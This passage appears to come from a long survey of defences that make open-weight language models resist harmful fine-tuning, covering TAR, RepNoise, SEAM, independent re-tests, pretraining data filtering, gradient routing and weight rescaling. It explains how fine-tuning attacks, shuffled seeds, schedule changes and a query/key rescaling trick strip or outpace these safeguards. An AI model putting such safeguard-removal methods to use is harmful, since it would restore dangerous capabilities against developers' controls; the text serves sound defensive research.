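On these averages, TAR did far better than any earlier method, but it lowered general ability by 10.6 points. Hossain and colleagues' later tests of a TAR model, described in the previous section, suggest a larger loss. A version of TAR for refusals did less well. After attacks, harmful requests to it succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model.

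Honest users could still fine-tune the biology model on economics, which raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP-Bio score only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But when TAR resisted an attack, the attacked model usually lost general ability too, so an honest user whose data happened to contain some of the forbidden material could end up with a damaged model.

The method can be adapted to resist a known attack. A two-stage attack broke an early version, raising its WMDP-Bio score to 58.7%. When the team added a 64-step version of that attack to the training, the score after the full 500-step attack fell to 29.7%. The method still worries security researchers because someone who steals the weights can look for a weakness the developer doesn't know about.

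### RepNoise: turning harmful states into noise

RepNoise, the method in *Representation Noising*, starts from the observation that gradient ascent mostly changes a model's last layers. The earlier layers still turn harmful text into well-organised internal states, and an attacker needs to retrain only the end of the calculation. RepNoise adds a term that acts on every layer:

loss = (loss on harmless text) + *α* × (distance from noise) − *β* × (loss on harmful answers)

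The middle term measures how far the distribution of internal states for harmful text is from random noise drawn from a bell curve. If the two matched exactly, the states would carry no information about the text that produced them. The researchers confirmed that the early layers matter by leaving some layers out of the training. The defence mostly still worked when they left out the last dozen or so, but it gave no protection when they left out the first ten.

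RepNoise did very well in its first tests. The researchers attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates and rated its answers with a classifier that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1. After the attacks, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13. RepNoise lowered the model's MMLU score only from 46% to 45%. It also resisted attacks that used kinds of harm left out of its training, as long as the examples came from the same collection. However, *Representation Noising* also reports that attackers could still beat the defence with higher learning rates and more data, or with harmful questions from a different collection. The second weakness matters because a real developer would not know which examples a thief was going to use.

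### SEAM: making the attack destroy the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) addresses a weakness of anchoring. Anchoring slows an attacker down, but the gradient of the loss on harmful data still leads toward a harmful model, so a stronger attack will still succeed. The paper's method, SEAM, leaves that gradient usable but trains the model to lose its general ability as the attacker follows it.

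Let *a* be the slope of the loss on harmful examples and *b* the slope on ordinary ones. Each is a list with one number per weight. SEAM minimises

loss = −ln *L*ₕ + *α* × (loss on refusals) + *β* × cos(*a*, *b*),

where cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖). The product *a*·*b* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. The cosine is 1 when the slopes point the same way and −1 when they are exactly opposed.

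In a model with only two weights, suppose the gradient of the harmful loss, *a*, is (3, 4) and the gradient of the ordinary loss, *b*, is (−4, −3). Then *a*·*b* is −24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is −0.96. If an attacker takes a step of −0.01 × *a*, then to a first approximation the harmful loss falls by 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 and the ordinary loss rises by 0.01 × 24 = 0.24. The attacker loses nearly as much ordinary ability as they gain in harmfulness.

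The term −ln *L*ₕ raises the harmful loss, so the attacker must fine-tune for longer and damages the model more in the process. The refusal term keeps the model usable until it is attacked. When Wang and colleagues left out the refusal term, the model's general ability fell almost to chance before any attack. When they left out the cosine term instead, attacks hardly damaged the model, so the cosine term does cause the self-destruction.

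Minimising the cosine requires knowing how the slope for each weight changes as every other weight moves. For a model with 7 billion weights, that would take a table of 49 billion billion numbers. SEAM avoids this table by estimating the effect, which it does by computing the slopes again at slightly shifted weights. Training takes 500 steps.

In the standard test, an attacker trained a defended Llama-2-7B for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples. A harder version used seven categories of harm for SEAM's training and different categories for the attack. The table lists harmfulness first, then average general ability across four tests.

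| Learning rate of attack | No defence | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0%, 51.6% | 3.8%, 50.9% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 27.1%, 51.9% | 11.7%, 49.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.5%, 50.2% | 1.5%, 47.7% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.2%, 49.1% | 0.0%, 37.3% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 77.5%, 48.9% | 0.0%, 26.6% |

The strongest attack left a model that could barely do anything. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. By that rule, the weakest attack in the table narrowly succeeded, although the resulting model was much less harmful than an undefended one.

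The SEAM paper also tests a few attacks adapted to the defence, such as hiding harmful examples among harmless ones, and SEAM held up. With 20% harmful data, the defended model's harmfulness reached 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. The paper leaves open whether SEAM would withstand an attack designed to keep the model's abilities intact, or work on very large models.

Self-destruction also has a limitation that no loss function can fix, because it destroys only the copy that the attacker is training. The attacker still has the original file, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time, and they can try again with different settings.

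### Re-tests of TAR and RepNoise

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the original teams' attacks on the published TAR and RepNoise models, using only the kinds of attack each team had said it defended against.

The RepNoise team's code presented the training examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the best of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They also repeated three attacks on TAR, running each five times with different random seeds. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%, but the best run of each passed 60%. The original figures were within the range of the new results, so nobody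 had misreported anything, but the best run matters because a thief can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

Other small changes also helped the attacker. When Qi and colleagues replaced the teams' own training programs with a widely used standard one, the attacks generally became more reliable. Against TAR, changing only how the learning rate varied over the run turned an attack that sometimes failed into one that always recovered most of the lost score. Qi and colleagues found that the gradients were enormous in the first few steps against TAR, and the resulting updates probably changed the weights so much that the model broke. Starting with a lower learning rate avoided this. Much of TAR's resistance may therefore have come from an unstable start to training rather than from missing knowledge.

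Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples also brought back much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model on the ordinary biology text whose content its developers had meant to preserve largely restored its WMDP-Bio score. Some of the first published TAR model's knowledge could be recovered without any further training. The model scored at chance in the standard test format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in its usual chat format and read the whole answer.

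Later work also found that the results depend a good deal on chance. In *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a master's-level study at MIT, Zhang (2025) found that the same attack on TAR succeeded from some starting conditions and failed from others. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reran RepNoise with three random seeds against one attack and obtained harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, so the defence looked more than twice as good with the first seed as with the second.

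### TAR's reply

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the finding about seeds and traced it to a data-loading fault. A library had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one, so their test attacks presented examples in orders already used during the model's tamper-resistance training. After correcting this, they repeated a 1,000-step attack five times. Results varied in the second half, but the attacker's loss stayed at a high plateau for the first 500 steps in all five runs. They report the same early plateau for nearly all their other attacks.

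They also explained why the models were vulnerable to chat formatting. The supposedly harmless data that TAR used to preserve ordinary ability had included dangerous material. They cleaned the data and trained new models. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the new biology model no longer had this weakness, but found it oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

In their 2024 abstract, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues wrote that adversaries could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. In the abstract of the version they published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they weakened the claim to hundreds of steps.

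Five hundred steps is nearly eight times as long as the attacks used in TAR's training, so the defence did generalise to longer attacks. But the delay is still short, because 500 steps take roughly half an hour on one chip and cost less than $2 at the prices used earlier for a model of about this size. The plateau also does not cover every attack of that length, since the team had found in its own tests that the defence was less reliable against LoRA and some unfamiliar learning rates.

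### Six defences under longer training

The re-tests changed seeds, software and settings. Zloczower and colleagues changed only how long the attacker trains. They applied six defences to each of four open-weight models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. The six were Vaccine, VAA, CTRAP and SDD, all described above, together with two others:

- SAM-unlearning, the NPO-SAM method from the previous section, which the researchers adapted from WMDP-Bio to harmful requests in general.
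- Booster, which simulates one harmful step and penalises the drop in harmful loss.

Every attack used LoRA and went through the same 9,000 harmful examples three times (three epochs), which took 3,375 steps of eight examples each. The researchers used three learning rates, for a total of 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 runs on defended models, plus 12 on undefended ones for comparison. At 21 points in each run, they tested the model on 1,000 harmful requests it had not seen in training and 600 ordinary multiple-choice questions. The examples had at most 512 tokens each, so a run processed no more than 14 million tokens, which would cost about $1.40 at the prices used above.

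In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. Its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. Most of the defended models became harmful within the first epoch, about when the undefended ones did. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made practically no difference by the end of those runs.

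The average conceals some large differences, as these four runs at the highest learning rate show:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | General ability, at release and at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451, 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574, 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455, 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425, 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable. With CTRAP, the attack slightly reduced the model's general ability, much less than the collapse CTRAP is designed to cause. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then declined, while general ability fell to about the level of guessing on four-option questions. A thief would have little use for the resulting model, even though the run counts among the 72 in which harmfulness rose.

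Zephyr defended with VAA is the real exception. Its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But it was already much weaker at release, scoring 0.425 on the ordinary questions, more than a third below undefended Zephyr's 0.664. VAA did not hold on the other three models, and nobody knows whether it would survive a longer attack on Zephyr.

The study has other gaps. Each run used a single seed, and changing the seed has overturned results in this field before. The researchers had also used the 600 questions to help choose settings for four of the defences, so the questions are not an independent test of those models' abilities. The six defences do not include RepNoise, TAR or SEAM. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that TAR and SEAM can also fail against attacks that involve no training.

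### The defender commits first

Zloczower and colleagues give a shared reason for these failures. The developer chooses a defence, trains it into the weights and cannot change anything after the theft. The attacker then examines the weights and decides how to train them and for how long. With each of the four templates, the developer has to decide in advance what sort of attack to prepare for, and the attacker can choose one the defence was not built for.

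The size of Δ limits defences against small changes. Suppose training has protected a model against any change of length up to 0.5, and each attack step moves the weights by 0.01 in the same direction. The 51st step takes the model outside the protected region. RepNoise scrambles the internal states that harmful text produces in the released model, but further training can build new ones. TAR's practice attacks end after 64 steps. SEAM makes the two slopes oppose each other at the released weights, but both slopes change as the weights move. Protection should therefore weaken with distance, though this doesn't prove that every such defence must fail within a distance that attackers can practically reach. VAA on Zephyr suggests that some may last longer than others.

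The developer could respond by training the model against longer simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and found that the longer the simulated attack, the longer the real attacker's loss stayed high. But 750 rounds of 64 steps add up to 48,000 simulated steps to resist a real attack of about 500. If that ratio stayed the same, resisting 5,000 steps would take 480,000 simulated steps, and the attacker could respond by training for 10,000. The developer would also have to pay for the extra training on every model, including those that are never stolen.

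This is why the length of the attack in a test matters. Security researchers who study attacks on image classifiers and similar systems have long advised doubling the attacker's effort and checking that the success rate stays the same. Zloczower and colleagues cite these researchers' observation that few realistic attackers could make 100 attempts at improvement but not 1,000. The original SEAM test stopped at 250 steps by default. A flat curve up to that point could come from a lasting defence or from one that fails at step 300.

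Qi and colleagues distinguish protecting a model against every attacker from protecting it against the average user, who may weaken its refusals by accident. A defence that fails against a determined thief could still work well for the second purpose. They recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence covers, as the makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating, for example, has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. That is useful if a guard will arrive within 15 minutes, but a thief who has copied a model's weights can work on them for as long as they like.

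## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Unlike unlearning, data filtering removes dangerous text before pretraining, so the model never learns what it contains and a thief has no hidden knowledge to recover. *Deep Ignorance*, the non-profit EleutherAI's summary of its research with the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb. That model would be of little use to a bomber even if it never refused a request.

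The drawback is that the developer has to decide what to leave out before pretraining, the most expensive stage of training. If the filter misses something important, the only thorough fix is to pretrain the model again.

### A keyword list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, the full paper on this research, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) used a two-stage filter to remove biology related to weapons from the training data. As a guide, they used 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of the WMDP tests had collected as examples of such knowledge.

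In the first stage, a program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, such as names of virus families and laboratory methods. A language model picked these terms out of the scientific papers. Documents that contain fewer than two of them go straight into the training data. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this way. The search is simple text matching, so it needs no AI chips.

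In the second stage, a classifier reads the documents that the keyword search flagged. It is a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled examples. It estimates the probability that each document contains the unwanted knowledge, and the filter removes any document with a probability above about 1%.

The second stage is needed because the keyword list flags a lot of harmless text. On one set of labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share is probably higher on the open web. The keyword list flagged more than 8% of the pretraining documents, but the two stages together removed less than 1% when the researchers raised the classifier's threshold to 50%.

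Building the filter and running both stages over all the training data took 0.83% as much compute as training one model.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were ordinary web text, and the last 50 billion were higher-quality material, including many scientific papers. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data processed with different versions of the filter.

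The "strong" filter used only the keyword list and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final phase. The "weak" filter treated the pretraining documents the same way but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. The researchers replaced the removed text with other documents so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

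O'Brien and colleagues also had to correct a weakness in WMDP-Bio. Anyone who always picks the longest answer scores 46% on it, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the options, so the researchers dropped those questions. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together and so cannot compare them for clues. In this version, they calculate how probable the model finds each answer by itself and count the most probable one as its choice.

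| Filter | WMDP-Bio without guessable questions | WMDP-Bio with options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the version that is harder to game, both filtered models scored close to chance. Their general ability hardly changed. The model trained with the strong filter averaged half a point lower than the unfiltered model, and the one trained with the weak filter averaged higher, mainly because of one reading test.

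The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge of this biology. The researchers stopped training it once it scored about 50% on the original WMDP-Bio and used the rest of their budget for filtering experiments. Filtering would have to keep far more knowledge out of a frontier model.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the scientific papers from which the WMDP-Bio questions came. The longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Some attacks changed all the weights, and others used LoRA. The filtered models resisted these attacks better than any of the unfiltered ones, including two protected with circuit breakers, which disrupt the calculations that lead to harmful answers. According to the paper, the improvement over such methods was more than tenfold.

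Thousands of steps of harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject, whereas the circuit breakers soon stopped working. This gives filtering an advantage over refusal training and most unlearning, which an honest user can undo by accident.

The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model on removed text, using the 80,000 documents from the final phase that the classifier had scored as most dangerous. The model learned less from these than from the same amount of text from the WMDP papers. The paper acknowledges that an attacker with everything the filter removed would probably do better.

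By the formula for training compute, the longest attack needed

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That takes one modern AI chip about nine hours and costs about $26 at the prices used earlier. The attack uses 0.06% of the compute needed to train the model. An amateur with $1,000, the smallest budget in Nevo's list, could run it nearly 40 times. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training material may be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and assembling a collection of truly dangerous documents would take rarer expertise. That would deter an amateur more than a state with its own weapons scientists. The papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so most of the expense was in knowing which ones to choose.

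### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

A filtered model can still use facts from a scientific paper that a user pastes into the prompt, just as it can summarise a news story from after its training. Many AI systems now search the web and add what they find to the prompt automatically.

O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 new questions, each based on one paper's abstract. They chose questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

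Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models largely solved this problem, because they disrupt the model's processing of dangerous text wherever it comes from. But circuit breakers are changes to the weights, so fine-tuning can reverse them. None of the defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, which a thief who has the weights can also do.

How much this matters depends on where the dangerous knowledge is. If a single document contains the whole recipe, a thief who has that document hardly needs a model. A capable model is more useful when the knowledge is scattered across hundreds of papers, or when the user has to diagnose why an experiment failed. The test used one abstract at a time and questions with one right answer, so it is weak evidence of how well a model trained without that knowledge would do at either task.

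O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had another AI model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This protected the model no better than filtering alone and often raised its test scores. They suspect that the false papers made the model more familiar with the subject, which helped it guess.

Filtering seems to suit facts better than behaviour. A laboratory technique, for example, is precise and appears in only a few documents. Other researchers have removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, but the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than ordinary ones. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models of this kind, filtering did not consistently help them resist fine-tuning. They suggest that rude or obliging answers don't require precise knowledge, so a model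 can produce them without having seen an example.

Nobody has published an equally long attack on a filtered model of frontier size, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence about scale. It filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering held back the learning of medicine more in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, it slowed that learning by a factor of about 7,000, measured in compute. This figure describes learning during pretraining, so it isn't an estimate of the compute needed for a fine-tuning attack, in which the attacker chooses the text.

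### Why ignorance does not guarantee slow learning

O'Brien and colleagues measured how certain models responded to certain attacks. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argued that a model's ignorance can't by itself guarantee that every attack will be slow. Two models may know equally little about a subject but learn it at very different speeds.

A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show this. Its input *x* is either 1 or −1, its output is *abx*, and the right answer is *x*. The loss is ½(*ab* − 1)², so the model is always right when *ab* = 1. If *a* starts at 0, the output is always 0, whatever the right answer is. One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes *a* from 0 to 0.1*b* and leaves *b* unchanged, so *ab* becomes 0.1*b*².

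| Starting value of *b* | Output before training | Product *ab* after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | always 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | always 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | always 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | always 0 | 0.9 |

All four versions behave identically before the attack and contain no information about the task. This kind of training nearly finishes in one step when *b* is 3, but never makes progress when *b* is 0, because both slopes are zero.

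The general argument uses the rescaling described earlier, which rewrites a model's weights in a way that changes how fast it learns but not its outputs:

1. Suppose someone offers a guarantee that any model with no information about a dangerous task will take at least *N* steps to learn it.
2. A rewritten model has exactly as much information as before, so the guarantee must cover every rewritten version too.
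3. *N* therefore cannot be larger than the recovery time of the fastest version.

The single-weight model used earlier to define recovery time starts with no information but can still recover in one step. A guarantee based only on missing information therefore offers no protection, because it cannot rule out recovery in one step.

Conversely, a model may retain information that has almost no effect on its behaviour. For example, suppose a single weight starts at 0 and is trained for one step, at a learning rate of 0.1, on a secret label that is either 1 or −1. The weight becomes 0.1 or −0.1. Twenty more steps on harmless examples labelled 0 shrink it to about 0.012 or −0.012. The model's output is now close to 0, but the weight's sign still fully reveals the secret label. Neither the information a model retains nor its behaviour determines the recovery time.

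Another experiment supports Rosati, Carbo and colleagues' earlier point that harmless training data can help a model learn a harmful task. A very small pretrained language model that they had not trained to sort news stories by topic learned to tell two topics apart in about 75 steps. The same network starting from random weights had not learned to do this after 1,000 steps. The pretrained model's head start came from ordinary language, which no filter for dangerous content would remove.

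None of this proves that filtering is useless. The paper describes its result as a limit on guarantees and says that filtering may slow attacks in practice. A guarantee would also have to restrict how quickly training can change the model.

### The test on the filtered models

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues then applied the argument to two of O'Brien and colleagues' models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. Language models calculate how much each earlier token matters to the current one by multiplying two lists of numbers, called queries and keys. If an attacker multiplies the weights that produce the queries by 8 and divides those that produce the keys by 8, the products and the model's output stay the same. This change takes one pass over those weights and no training data.

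They fine-tuned each model on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions, four at a time, for 293 steps, and kept 100 other questions for testing. The table shows the average of three runs, except in the last column, which shows the median.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
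| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

After the weights were rewritten, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. The researchers could also make the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one without removing any documents. They conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured was an artefact of how the weights were written, and that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" after accounting for this.

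The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. On the held-out questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one. With 100 questions and three runs, that gap could be due to chance or to a real benefit of filtering. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers sped up only the filtered model. The unfiltered model might have become faster too, and a thief would use the fastest version of whichever model they had.

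Another problem is that this attack used the full WMDP-Bio set, including the 405 questions that a model can answer from the options alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice at multiple-choice tests. Always picking the longest answer would score about as well as the filtered model did on the held-out questions before rewriting.

The attack was also very different from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It used exam questions instead of scientific papers, a basic form of gradient descent, and 293 steps instead of 10,000. Rewriting may have less effect with the more refined update rules that most people use, which the paper says need separate analysis.

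Even so, the figure of 10,000 steps now looks much less reliable. In this attack, the filtered model as released reached 60% only 25 steps later than the unfiltered one, and the researchers checked accuracy only every 25 steps. Filtering has withstood fine-tuning on scientific papers for longer than other safeguards have, but the evidence doesn't show how long it would withstand the best available attack. Anyone who tests a filtered model should also test rewritten versions of the model.

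### Filtering at AI companies

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic. The researchers used a small language model, fine-tuned to recognise text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to remove that text from the training data. For each comparison, they trained two models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data.

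The filter lowered the model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. Among these harmless subjects, stricter filtering mostly lowered scores in chemistry and biology, which are closest to the dangerous ones.

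The most accurate classifier in preliminary tests was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model given written instructions on what to flag, but running it over all the training data would have cost too much. When the team used it only to double-check what the small model had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. The team thinks this happened because the artificial documents in the preliminary tests were too unlike real web pages.

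Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work, so their result can't be compared with the 10,000-step test. The remaining 5.8 points also mean the model still had some of the unwanted knowledge before any attack.

Other companies have disclosed less. OpenAI says it filtered the training data for gpt-oss, particularly to remove hazardous biology, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that companies conceal the details because of competition and copyright concerns. Outsiders cannot tell how much a filter achieved unless they know how much data the company removed and how the model would have scored without the filtering.

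In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. It also trained an unfiltered version and gave both an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

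The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%. The new model gained 48 points with the cuts and would have gained 57 without them, so the cuts prevented only a sixth of the improvement. The released model was far better at hacking than its predecessor, though somewhat worse than DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

Moonshot may also have made its cuts after pretraining, in which case they would not test pretraining filters. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, that base still contained whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining.

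### Skills that attackers and defenders share

Another reason Moonshot's cuts had so little effect is that finding flaws in programs takes the same abilities as fixing bugs. Both require reading code, working out what it will do with unexpected input, and testing the idea. A filter can remove articles about attacks, but removing the underlying skill would mean removing much of the material on programming and debugging, and few people would want the resulting model. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

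Models also acquire skills that no document in their training data explains. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Maier notes that K3.1 Pro had much more of this training than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task. A model that practises difficult programming problems may get better at exploiting flaws even without documents on how to do it. That would account for most of the jump from 33.3% to 81%, though Moonshot's figures don't separate the causes.

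Biology has a milder version of the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list includes "inactivated vaccine" and "antimicrobial surfaces", and a model trained without text on such subjects will be less useful to a doctor. Still, many of the most dangerous details are in a small number of specialised papers, so a filter can remove them and leave most of biology. A filtered model can still use papers included in its prompt, so a developer could also give the removed papers to approved researchers.

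### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters also miss some dangerous documents. Even one that catches 98% of them lets through 20,000 of every million, and a large model may learn a good deal from those. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, deals with this by letting the model learn the dangerous material in a part of the network that the developer can later delete.

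Before training, the developer reserves some of the model's weights for the dangerous subject. On text labelled as dangerous, training updates only those weights. On other text, training updates the other weights as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should remove the dangerous knowledge and leave the model's other knowledge intact.

Gradient routing's advantage over filtering is in how it handles dangerous documents that nobody labelled. If a filter misses one, every weight in the model learns from it. With gradient routing, the reserved weights may already predict the document well. If they help the model give the right word a probability of 0.9, the loss on that word is only about 0.1 and the slope is small, so the general weights change very little. The reserved weights therefore tend to absorb the unlabelled material, though they are not guaranteed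 to absorb all of it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) tested a refined version, selective gradient masking, by removing biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, the method removed more of this knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other abilities. Restoring the knowledge took an attacker seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU, an unlearning method. But RMU is a weak baseline, since fine-tuning undid it in about 30 steps in the tests described earlier.

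Rosati, Carbo and colleagues' objection applies here too, because deleting the reserved weights removes information but doesn't control how fast the remaining weights can learn. But the method lets a developer get two models from one training run, a complete one for approved biologists and a reduced one for everyone else. The reserved weights could be a small part of the model, and the developer could store them separately under much stricter security. A thief who took only the general weights would get the reduced model, but the complete model could still be stolen from a server running it.

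## Rewriting the weights to slow an attacker's training, and the proven limit

Some researchers have tried to control how fast a model can learn by rewriting its finished weights so that it gives the same answers but is very hard to train further. This is the closest counterpart so far to a password work factor, which lets a website set how much computation each password guess takes. Filtering a model's training data or rehearsing attacks on it doesn't give a developer that kind of control over learning speed.

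### Why curvature limits each update

The slope of the loss shows which way to move a weight, but the slope itself changes as the weight moves. Curvature measures how quickly it changes. If a weight *w* has the loss ½*Cw*², the slope is *Cw* and the curvature is *C*. One training step with learning rate *η* gives

new *w* = (1 − *ηC*) × old *w*.

If the learning rate *η* is 1/*C*, where *C* is the curvature of the loss, training reaches the minimum in one step. If *η* is above 2/*C*, every step overshoots and ends further from the minimum than it started, so the loss grows until the model is useless. High curvature therefore forces an attacker to use a low learning rate.

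In a model with many weights, the curvature depends on the direction of movement. The smoothness constant *L* sets a ceiling on it: moving the weights by a distance *d* changes the slope by at most *L* × *d*. For a bowl-shaped loss, the best general method that uses only slopes, due to the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, is sure to get within *ε* of the lowest loss after

√(2*LD*²/*ε*) − 1 steps,

where *D* is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. If *D* is 1 and *ε* is 0.01, that is 14 steps when *L* is 1 and about 1,400 when *L* is 10,000. The formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, so a particular attack may need fewer.

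Rosati, Zeng and colleagues chose curvature after rejecting two other ways to slow an attacker. One was to leave the model at a local minimum of the harmful loss, where every small change to the weights increases that loss. These minima are rare in large networks and hard to find, and the randomness of training can move an attacker's model out of them. The other was to increase *D*, but earlier attempts at this had failed.

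### An example with two weights

Suppose a model's output is *b* × *a* × *x*, with both weights equal to 1, and an attacker wants the output to be 2*x*. For *x* = 1, the loss is ½(*ba* − 2)². Before release, the developer multiplies *a* by *α* and divides *b* by *α*. The output stays the same, but the loss's curvature in *b*, which is *a*², rises by a factor of *α*². The largest stable learning rate for *b* therefore falls by the same factor.

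| *α* | Output before training | Curvature in *b* | Largest stable rate for *b* | Output after one step at a rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.02 | 11 |
| 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 1,001 |

An attacker who notices the problem can lower the learning rate. With *α* = 100 and a rate of 0.0001, training *b* alone reaches the target in one step, so high curvature alone does not slow the attacker. The delay comes from other weights that share the low rate. Suppose the attack must also move a third weight, *c*, from 0 to 1, with the loss ½(*c* − 1)². At a rate of 1, this takes one step. At 0.0001, it takes about 23,000 steps to cut that loss to a hundredth of its starting value.

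Most attackers would use Adam or a similar update rule, which adjusts for the size of recent slopes so that each weight moves by roughly *η* per step. Moving *b* by *η* changes the output by *αη*, so the stable rate falls by a factor of about *α* instead of *α*².

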